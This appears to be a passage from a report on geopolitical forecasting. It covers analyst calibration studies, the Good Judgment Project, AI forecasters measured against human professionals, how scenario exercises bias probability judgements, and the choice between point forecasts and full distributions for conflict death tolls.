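Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found the opposite bias in forecasts that analysts made as part of their jobs. They studied 1,514 forecasts from reports that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011, mostly on the Middle East and Africa. The internal versions of the reports gave each forecast one of nine probabilities. For example, one forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

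The analysts' Brier score breaks down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

Someone who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this by raising the odds to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, then becomes about 11 to 1, or 92%. With the results rounded to the analysts' own scale, 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%, and the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones.

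About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to have a clear outcome, so they had to be left out. Including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

Later studies of Canadian intelligence support the finding. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and found the same underconfidence, with no sign that easy topics explained the accuracy. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. They added that much of the accuracy is lost if readers interpret the words for themselves, which is a good reason to print numerical probabilities.

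The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Friedman's officials had to answer questions that someone else chose, on many subjects, in a survey with no consequences for them. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well and chose what to forecast, so they could leave out events they had no idea about. They consulted colleagues, and their managers reviewed their work. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to defend a forecast to sceptical readers encourages caution. Underconfidence was greater for harder and more important forecasts, which fits this explanation. But nobody gave the same people both tasks, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

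Intelligence analysts are not always underconfident. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were very overconfident at first and improved over time. He also cites a study of 99 American forecasts on various subjects, which found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others. An agency therefore has to examine its own record before it adjusts its numbers. The Canadian correction would have made Friedman's officials even more overconfident.

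Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence less serious than overconfidence. That is usually right for intelligence work, but underconfidence can also be expensive. In the earlier example, B's government calls up its reserves if the chance of invasion is above 20%. Analysts who say 25% when such invasions happen about 10% of the time would prompt a call-up that costs $1 billion and saves, on average, only $500 million.

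### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of what improves geopolitical forecasts was a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. Five research teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions were due to resolve in one month to one year.

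The organisers chose questions about events they thought were 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that a question can't reveal skill if everyone gets it right or nobody can do better than chance.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited its forecasters online. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes them as mostly American men with degrees and gives their average age as 40. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams for the following year. It also gave randomly selected forecasters a one-hour training course and ran a prediction market.

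The project's Brier score was 60% lower than the control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second. It also did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information. These figures come from Tetlock, who had an obvious interest in the result, but IARPA oversaw data collection and scoring and archived the forecasts for others to inspect.

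The tournament used the original Brier score, which is twice as high for yes-or-no questions as the version used here. Converted to the version used here, the best individual score in the second year was 0.07, close to what someone would get by giving 93% to a series of events and being right 93% of the time. A typical participant scored about 0.16, equivalent to giving 80% and being right 80% of the time.

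Comparing the Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 with the best individual's similar score would be unfair, because IARPA removed questions with obvious answers, while the analysts' reports could include them.

The best forecasters' results reflected skill as well as luck. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status the next year, whereas about 2% would have done so if the ranking had been random. They scored higher than other participants on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often. A model that combined such traits with training and teamwork had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people.

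Correlations can't show whether frequent updating makes people more accurate or whether keen, able forecasters update more. The evidence for training is stronger, because the project assigned it at random, and trained forecasters did better in all four years. The course covered base rates, averaging several estimates and common biases. Of the lessons forecasters reported using, only the use of comparison classes (base rates from similar cases) was associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo could find no data behind Tetlock's claim that a commitment to self-improvement predicts success about three times as strongly as intelligence does.

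Combining forecasts also made the project much more accurate. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the average of individual forecasts by about 10%, the prediction market beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the market by 15% to 30%. For its official forecasts, the project combined its volunteers' probabilities and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, a step called extremising.

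Extremising makes sense when people know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%. One then learns that A has moved ammunition to the border, and the other that A has recalled its ambassador. Each moves to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, so their average is 70%. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. If both forecasters had instead read the same report about the ammunition, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse. A group therefore has to learn from its past record how much to extremise.

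### Longer horizons

Forecasts are usually less accurate for events further in the future. Suppose A and B are hostile today, and each year there is a 20% chance that their relationship switches from hostile to friendly or back. The table shows the correct probability that they will be hostile in a given year, and the expected Brier score for a forecaster who gives that probability.

| Years ahead | Probability of hostility | Expected Brier score |
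|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.160 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.218 |
| 5 | 54% | 0.248 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.250 |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated throughout, but knowing today's situation barely helps her forecast more than five years ahead. How quickly that knowledge stops being useful depends on what she is forecasting. A ceasefire may be hard to forecast even ten weeks ahead, whereas it is easy to forecast in 2026 how many 18-year-olds there will be in 2036.

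For forecasts up to a year ahead, skill can make up for a longer time horizon. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. Mandel and Barnes found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for the next six months and those for about six months to a year, although analysts may have attempted the longer-range forecasts only when they felt able to make them.

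But in Tetlock's earlier study, which Kokotajlo dates to 1987–2003, many experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple statistical rules, some of which just extended recent trends. The experts who did best drew on many ideas and doubted their own ability to forecast, while those who applied one big theory to everything did worst. Kokotajlo concludes from this research that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

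More recent evidence covers forecasts up to about three years ahead. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. That result doesn't show which group's forecasts to trust for the rest of the century.

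Few people have a long-range forecasting record that anyone can score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge, and that this problem is often worse for long-range forecasts. Forecasters also can't learn from mistakes that come to light only after twenty years. The defence ministry's probabilities for 2036 therefore have much less support than a forecast for next spring, even if the same people make both.

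### AI forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions due to resolve within months. They had caught up quickly. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

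| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the spring of 2025, the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

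Results from other competitions are similar. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the competition results support his new view.

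ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about conflict data, economics and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern novel, one-off events where looking up past data helps less.

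Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the test compares new AI systems with an old human record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its own statistical adjustment for the time gap is growing less reliable. The Metaculus tournament avoids this problem because its professionals and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and it also found that humans and AI performed nearly equally.

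An AI system can match the best human forecasters without beating the market. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market prices they were shown. Humans and AI may therefore score alike on those questions partly because both could start from the same price.

These tests mix geopolitics with business, technology and other subjects, so they don't give a separate record for wars and ceasefires. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies the open problem as how well AI does on less usual questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Decomposition depends on those questions. AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster than those from a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A ministry could now ask for probabilities on hundreds of indicators,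 which would also give it enough answers to check the calibration of its source.

### Events too rare to check

Checking calibration requires events that sometimes happen. Suppose one forecaster gives a major nuclear war a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 1%. A century without such a war has a probability of 90% if the first is right and 37% if the second is right. Such a century would therefore make the lower figure somewhat more credible, but it would not show which was right. If each year is independent, a true chance of 1% would look implausible only after about 300 years without a war, when the probability of going that long without one falls below 5%. For a true chance of 0.1%, this would take about 3,000 years, and the world would have changed radically long before then.

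The Brier score barely distinguishes a 0.1% forecast of war from a 1% forecast, even though the second is ten times the first. In a year without war, the two forecasters score 0.000001 and 0.0001, a difference too small to notice when averaged with their scores on other questions. If war came, they would score 0.998 and 0.980. A logarithmic score would penalize the lower forecast much more heavily, but only after the war had happened.

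Good results on ordinary questions are also weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate superforecasters' skill with a warning system that catches 50% of real events and raises a false alarm in 16% of other cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If 30% of crises lead to war, 57% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct. If only one crisis in 1,000 leads to war, about one alarm in 320 is correct.

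The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors attacked superforecasting on these grounds, calling it a "masquerade" that can't measure the risk of extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues reply that IARPA never designed its tournaments to do so. They concede that training and selecting forecasters will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. But they argue that governments can't avoid judging such probabilities, because they can't prepare fully for every conceivable disaster. A president who, in the autumn of 2019, raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% would have had good reason to act differently.

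This defence makes a persuasive case that such numbers are needed, but it doesn't make them accurate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest forecasting smaller events that may give early warning of larger ones, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, which happen often enough for forecasters to build a record. Forecasters would still have to judge the chance that a clash would grow into a war between the United States and China, and nobody could check that judgement in the same way.

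## How imagining scenarios changes probability judgements

A forecaster judging the chance that a naval clash will grow into a war usually starts by imagining how it could happen. This may improve her estimate by reminding her of a route to war she had overlooked, but it may also make that route seem more likely than it is. Experiments have found evidence of both effects, so it matters when and how she uses scenarios.

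### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters for this error at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and published the results the following year. Most of the 115 participants were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The table shows the average answers, along with those from a similar question about oil and one that 245 Canadian students answered about floods. (The averages are geometric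 means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

| Outcome | Judged alone | Judged together with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1%, caused by an earthquake in California |

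One group of forecasters judged a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations together to be more than three times as likely as another group judged the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely both are. A suspension would be quite likely after an invasion, and this raises people's estimate of both events happening, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

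Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. A more charitable explanation is that those who judged the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland, in which case the scenario gave the other group a good reason to give a higher probability. The result for oil fits this explanation, since Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the gap was smaller there because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind.

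But forgetfulness can't explain errors people make when they see both versions. In another of the experiments, 115 students read about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% rated "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" as more probable than "has had one or more heart attacks". When the man over 55 was a different person, so that his age could not help explain the heart attack, the share who made the error fell to 29%. A plausible link between two events evidently makes the pair seem more likely.

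Scenarios can also make plans look too safe. A story in which a ceasefire succeeds is easy to believe if each step is likely, even when the small risks together make failure probable. The ceasefire can fail in many ways, but each is unlikely, so none makes a convincing story. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but could be very misleading as the main way to judge its probability.

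### Support theory and unpacking

Amos Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, later proposed a more general account called support theory. It treats a judged probability as a response to the description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

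s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)],

where s stands for support. The theory's central assumption is that splitting a description into specific parts, known as unpacking, usually raises its total support, because the details remind people of possibilities and make them vivid.

Suppose a ceasefire will either hold for a year or collapse, and an analyst gives "it holds" a support (perceived strength of evidence) of 6 and "it collapses" a support of 4. The judged probability of collapse is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The analyst then describes three ways it could collapse: a rebel faction refuses to disarm, soldiers shell a market town, or someone murders the chief negotiator. If each has a support of 2, collapse has a total support of 6, and its judged probability rises to 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the ceasefire.

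The error grows if people judge each possibility separately. The analyst compares the murder of the negotiator with "anything else", a vague phrase that brings less to mind than a list of the alternatives would. If the murder has a support of 2 and "anything else" has a support of 8, she gives the murder a probability of 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. She gives the other two routes 20% each. Together with the 60% she first gave to the ceasefire holding, her probabilities add up to 120%.

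Researchers have found estimates that add up to more than 100% even for everyday subjects. When people estimated the percentage of couples with a particular number of children, their answers for zero, one, two and three children added up to 145%, before counting larger families.

### Tetlock's experiments with political experts

Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in chapter 7 of his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts imagined ways Canada could break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), only some of them specialised in the country concerned. In one Canadian scenario, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States.

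Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for the Canadian outcomes was 158%. The experts had raised the probabilities of the outcomes they imagined without lowering the others enough. Tetlock's explanation, which is close to support theory, is that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and people struggle to keep all the alternatives in mind.

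The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the total of 158%, which would be wrong whatever happened. Canada stayed together, so anything that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to worsen the scores. If Quebec had seceded, the same exercise might have looked like good preparation.

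The scenario exercise most distorted the probability judgements of specialists in the country concerned who drew on many ideas. Tetlock called experts who think this way foxes, and had found that they forecast best. These specialists knew enough to fill in the details of each story and were willing to take it seriously. Hedgehogs, his name for experts with one big theory, tended to scoff at scenarios that didn't fit it, so the exercise distorted their judgements less.

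### Opposite questions

A single sentence can have a similar effect, even without a story. In the survey behind *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman gave national security officials 280 questions that each had two opposite versions. For example, half of the officials might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% on 244 of the 280 questions.

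The excess, about five percentage points per statement, is much smaller than in Tetlock's experiment. It is also harder to explain, because support theory's formula always gives a total of 100% when there are only two rival claims, so unpacking can't fully explain it. Friedman suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they may tend to agree with whatever they are asked about. He found a matching imbalance in the officials' verbal estimates. They were wrong much less often when they gave a statement a "remote chance" (only 12% of these were true) than when they called one "almost certain".

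Friedman concludes that analysts should weigh several hypotheses at once. In 2002, American analysts studied whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and some evidence at the time suggested this. Friedman thinks the focus on nuclear weapons may have strengthened the analysts' tendency to believe the claim they were examining. They could instead have divided their probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses.

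His survey did not test this advice, and support theory suggests a condition for it. Analysts have to divide 100% among the hypotheses, because if they judged each one separately, they could make the same mistake as Tetlock's experts. With a yes-or-no question, a forecaster can ask it both ways. Suppose B's analysts put the chance that A will invade at 35%, and their colleagues put the chance that it won't at 75%, which implies a 25% chance of invasion. The two groups then have a 10-point gap to discuss, and the midpoint, 30%, is a reasonable starting point.

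### When scenarios might reduce overconfidence

The tendency to overrate imagined events could help overconfident people. In 1993, Schoemaker reported two experiments on how scenarios affect the ranges people give for uncertain quantities, and two more on whether people's beliefs are consistent. He concluded that scenario planning seems to help by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

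Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a border war would kill between 500 and 3,000 people. She then imagines how the fighting could reach B's capital, and raises the top of her range to 15,000. The story may make that outcome seem more likely than it is. But if her ranges are usually too narrow, the wider one is probably closer to the truth. (Derbyshire's experiment with the word "surprising" also produced wider ranges, but did not show whether they were better.)

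Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, examined the common belief that considering several scenarios prevents overconfidence in any one forecast. According to Phadnis (2017), their conclusions about confidence contradicted Schoemaker's. Phadnis searched for experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement and found only three, all of which used students. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, cite Kuhn and Sniezek when they warn that building scenarios may make people too confident that they can anticipate the future.

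The two effects can occur together. An analyst who has worked out how a war could spread may give a wider range for the death toll and still feel more confident that she understands how the war would unfold. Wright and Goodwin recommend using several scenarios with different chains of causes, so that no single scenario dominates people's thinking. They consider this only a partial remedy, because all the scenarios may come from the same assumptions. Participants in scenario exercises tend to favour familiar economic factors, such as exchange rates, and whatever has recently been in the news.

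They also propose working backwards. Planners state the best and worst results they think possible, then make each more extreme and ask what could cause it. For the border war, B's planners might assume that 30,000 people have already died and try to explain why. Wright and Goodwin cite an experiment in which people thought of more causes when they imagined that an event had already happened. Working backwards therefore helps planners find neglected dangers, but it is a poor way to judge how likely those dangers are, because thinking of more causes for 30,000 deaths will tend to make that toll seem more likely.

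Whether scenarios improve a probability estimate depends on where the forecaster starts. Suppose the right probability of war is 10%. An exercise that raises one official's estimate from 2% to 8% makes it more accurate, but one that raises a colleague's from 10% to 25% makes it less accurate. Tetlock's results suggest that the exercise can change the wrong people's estimates. The hedgehogs, who had more need to consider other possibilities, resisted it, while the foxes, who already considered them, raised their estimates too much.

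### Evidence from organisations

Research on real organisations does little to settle the question. fp21 reviewed more than 100 books and articles and found strong evidence for training forecasters and for statistical prediction, but little for foresight, its term for watching for early signs of change and building scenarios from them. The review treats this as a reason for caution rather than rejection, because researchers have mostly not tested foresight and it may still work.

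The effects of scenario planning are hard to judge partly because practitioners often measure publication counts and participant satisfaction. Supporters write many of the case studies, and some researchers also work as consultants, so they have a reason to find that it helps. A review by the Association of Professional Futurists included 12 studies of outcomes, but only two examined how training affected individuals. In one, university students who had taken a course on the future were more open to alternatives than other students but no more inclined to think long-term. The other measured only whether students were interested in the material and liked the course.

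A more encouraging study assessed how much foresight 70 firms needed and practised in 2008, and compared this with their profits in 2015. Firms whose practice matched their needs averaged 16% profitability, compared with 10% for those that did slightly too little or too much. But well-run firms may be better both at judging how much planning they need and at making money, and profits don't measure whether anyone's probability judgements improved.

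A workshop's effects may also fade. Twenty years after a scenario project on New Zealand's health system, participants recalled that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. A year after a workshop on farming in Mali, 62% of participants credited it with changes in their behaviour, but the researchers doubted that all the changes were new or due to the workshop.

### Scenario training and probability training

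The Good Judgment Project offers a better test, because it assigned people to training at random and scored their forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes two courses from the tournament's first year, each lasting about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100% across a complete list of outcomes. The probability course was an early version of the project's training in base rates and common biases.

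People with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. If the two courses had been equally good, a difference this large between them would have arisen by chance about 3% of the time. The table averages the scores of people who worked alone, people who could see the crowd's forecasts and people who worked in teams, converted to the version of the Brier score used here. It covers questions open for at least a month.

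| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.138 |
| Scenario | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Probability | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.118 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters knew least and had most to gain from thinking of new possibilities. Later, forecasters with scenario training did barely better than untrained ones, while those with probability training kept their advantage.

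However, the evidence that probability training works better than scenario training is weaker than the evidence that both help. When members of the project later examined only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the first year, they found no difference between the courses. Compared with people who had no training, those who took the scenario course scored 11% better and those who took the probability course scored 10% better.

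These results are compatible with Tetlock's experiments. His experts built vivid stories about one country and then judged how likely each outcome was, whereas the tournament's forecasters learned to avoid the error his experts made. The forecasters also predicted events a few months away and received regular scores. The tournament shows that some scenario thinking, taught with safeguards, can improve short-range forecasts, but not that a scenario workshop about 2036 will improve anyone's probability estimates.

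### Totals and base rates

Scaling a total of 120% down to 100% makes the figures add up but leaves part of the error in place. In the ceasefire example, the analyst gave 60% to the ceasefire holding and 20% to each of three routes to collapse. Dividing every figure by 1.2 gives 50% to holding and 50% to collapse. Collapse has risen from 40% to 50% only because she described it in more detail. If she had instead described three ways for the ceasefire to hold, the error would probably have gone in the other direction.

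She can avoid this by settling the overall figure before she writes any stories. Suppose 40% of comparable ceasefires have collapsed within a year. She starts with a 40% chance of collapse and divides it among the routes, with perhaps 12% for each of the three and 4% for any others. If she then thinks of a new story, its share comes out of the 40%, and the chance that the ceasefire holds stays at 60%. She should change the 40% only in response to specific news, such as that a rebel faction has already refused to disarm. Thinking of a route she had overlooked isn't enough, because the base rate already counts collapses that happened in ways nobody had foreseen.

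Unprecedented events have no good base rate, but a forecaster can still make her probabilities for the possible outcomes add up to 100% and check whether her probability for an outcome rises whenever she splits it into more parts. She can also imagine 1,000 similar cases and estimate how many would end each way, since people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they judge counts instead of probabilities.

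Researchers have tested parts of this remedy. In an experiment that fp21 describes, forecasters who worked systematically through similar past cases were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for those who did not. The Good Judgment Project came closest to testing all of it. In its second year it merged the two courses, teaching people both to use base rates and to make their probabilities add up to 100%, and they scored 12% better than people with no training that year. Mellers and colleagues note that some of the untrained group had taken the scenario course the year before, so the real benefit may have been larger. But the merged course taught many other things, so the improvement can't be credited to these two rules. The project also didn't compare people who set the overall probability before writing scenarios with people who set it afterwards, so its results don't show whether the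 order matters.

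## Point forecasts and full distributions of a quantity

An analyst who gives a ceasefire a 40% chance of collapse may still need to estimate how many people would die if it collapsed. Most conflict-forecasting systems give that estimate as a point forecast, which is a single number. Point forecasts suit death tolls badly because tolls are usually zero and occasionally very large. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that even for whole countries, 87% of monthly tolls are zero.

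### The best guess depends on the penalty for error

Suppose a border district has a 99% chance of no deaths next month and a 1% chance of 120 deaths, while a second district has a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. A forecaster who can publish only one number for each district has to decide which errors matter most.

| Penalty for a miss | Best single number | First district | Second district |
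|---|---|---|---|
| The square of its size | Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Its size | Median | 0 | 2 |
| The same for every miss | Mode (most likely value) | 0 | 2 |

The expected squared error equals the variance of the toll plus the squared gap between the forecast and the mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, so she minimizes the expected error by reporting the mean. The mean is 1.2 in both districts (0.01 × 120 in the first and 0.60 × 2 in the second).

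If the penalty is the size of the miss, she should keep raising her number for as long as the toll is more likely than not to be higher, and stop at the median. In the first district a forecast of zero misses by 1.2 deaths on average. A forecast of 1.2 misses by twice as much:

0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 118.8 = 2.4.

If every wrong forecast counts equally, however large the error, a forecaster should name the most likely death toll, which here is zero. That forecast will be right 99% of the time, whereas a forecast of 1.2 deaths will always be wrong because a toll must be a whole number.

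None of these numbers would warn anyone about the first district. The median and the mode are zero, and the mean suggests a minor clash and is the same as the second district's. Yet a clinic that could cope with the second district's fighting would be overwhelmed if the worst happened in the first. (Hegre and colleagues use a similar pair of cases but put one death in the second, which gives a mean of 0.6 instead of the 1.2 they state.)

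Errors in one direction can also be more harmful than errors in the other. Suppose that, for an aid agency, underestimating a war's death toll is nine times as harmful, per death of error, as overestimating it. The agency's best single number is then the 90th percentile, the toll that the war has a 90% chance of not exceeding, because 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%. In the earlier forecast for the border war, tolls below 1,000 had a probability of 70% and tolls below 10,000 had 92%, so the 90th percentile is several thousand deaths. An agency that considered the two errors equally harmful would plan for the median, which is only a few dozen. Publishing the full distribution lets each agency find the number it needs, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess which kind of agency will read the forecast.

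One advantage of means is that they can be added. If 100 districts are like the first one, the expected total is 120 deaths, which is a sensible basis for a regional budget, whereas adding the medians gives zero. But the expected total is the same whether or not the districts' risks are linked, so it doesn't show how the risk is spread. If the districts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one has fighting and only about one chance in 300 that five or more do. If any war would spread to all of them, there is a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 12,000.

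Readers can also mistake a mean for a prediction of what will happen in each place. *The geometry of conflict* compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, predicted that 19 half-degree squares would each have more than seven deaths, but only seven squares did. The paper calls this overprediction and notes that the forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. If the figures were means, they could still have been right. For example, if each of the 19 squares had a 37% chance of 20 deaths and a 63% chance of none, every mean would have been 7.4, but only about seven squares would have been expected to have more than seven deaths. Readers can't tell such a forecast from a bad one using only a map of means.

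### The argument from tail risk

The main argument for publishing distributions is that they can show tail risk, the small chance of a disaster. PRIO argues that policymakers could act earlier if they knew both that ten deaths were expected on average next month and that there was a small chance of 1,000. With a mean of ten, the chance of 1,000 deaths could be anywhere from zero to 1%. It could not be higher, because a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths already accounts for all ten.

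Hegre and colleagues add that a distribution can show a rising risk of violence in places with little previous violence, where point forecasts tend to stay at zero until the fighting begins. If the chance of 120 deaths rises from 1% to 5%, the median and mode don't change, but the risk is five times as high and a government has more reason to send mediators.

A single probability forecast, such as "There is a 5% chance of at least 100 deaths", can also give this warning, and it may be all that a particular clinic needs. A full distribution is more useful when readers care about different thresholds, or when the forecaster doesn't know which ones they care about.

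The harder objection is that forecasters know least about the tail of a distribution, because they can rarely check their estimates of rare events. A published tail may therefore reflect little more than the modeller's choice of formula. That is a reason to test distributions carefully, but a point forecast of zero doesn't avoid the problem, because most readers will take it to mean that the risk is negligible, which is also a claim about the tail that nobody has examined.

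### How forecasters state a distribution

Forecasters usually state a distribution as bins, quantiles or samples. Bins divide the possible tolls into ranges and give each a probability, as in the earlier forecast for the border war. Quantiles fix the probabilities and give the toll for each, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These percentiles can hide a risk the reader needs to know about. In the first district all three are zero, and the risk appears only if the forecaster also gives a percentile above the 99th.

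Samples are lists of imagined outcomes in which each value appears in proportion to its probability. For the first district, 1,000 samples would be 990 zeros and ten entries of 120. Samples can represent a distribution of any shape, but even 1,000 of them can barely represent a risk of one in 1,000.

Mittermaier and colleagues produce their samples in two steps. One model estimates the chance that a square will have any deaths in a given month, and a second, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many there would be. If the first model gives 3%, the program draws 30 samples from the second model and sets the other 970 to zero. This method suits data in which the causes of an outbreak of violence may differ from the causes of a high death toll.

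Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, instead simulate how a country moves between four states. A country is at peace if it had no conflict deaths this month or last, and at war if it had deaths in both. It is in escalation if deaths have just begun, and in de-escalation if they have just stopped. The program draws each month's state at random, using probabilities that depend on the current state and on conditions in the country, and then draws a death toll consistent with the new state. The tolls from many runs form the distribution.

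A modeller who has only a point forecast can turn it into a full distribution by assuming a formula. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, a preprint of the later article, offered to do this with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur when their average rate is known. They warned that it probably understates the uncertainty. For the first district's mean of 1.2, it gives a 30% chance of no deaths and less than one chance in a million of ten or more. The true chances are 99% and 1%, so the conversion greatly overstates the chance of a few deaths and understates the chance of many.

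### Three ways to score a distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a forecast with the outcome at every possible threshold. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a toll of x or lower. Once the actual toll y is known, the ideal answer for each x is 1 if y was x or lower, and 0 if it was higher. The score adds up the squared gaps:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

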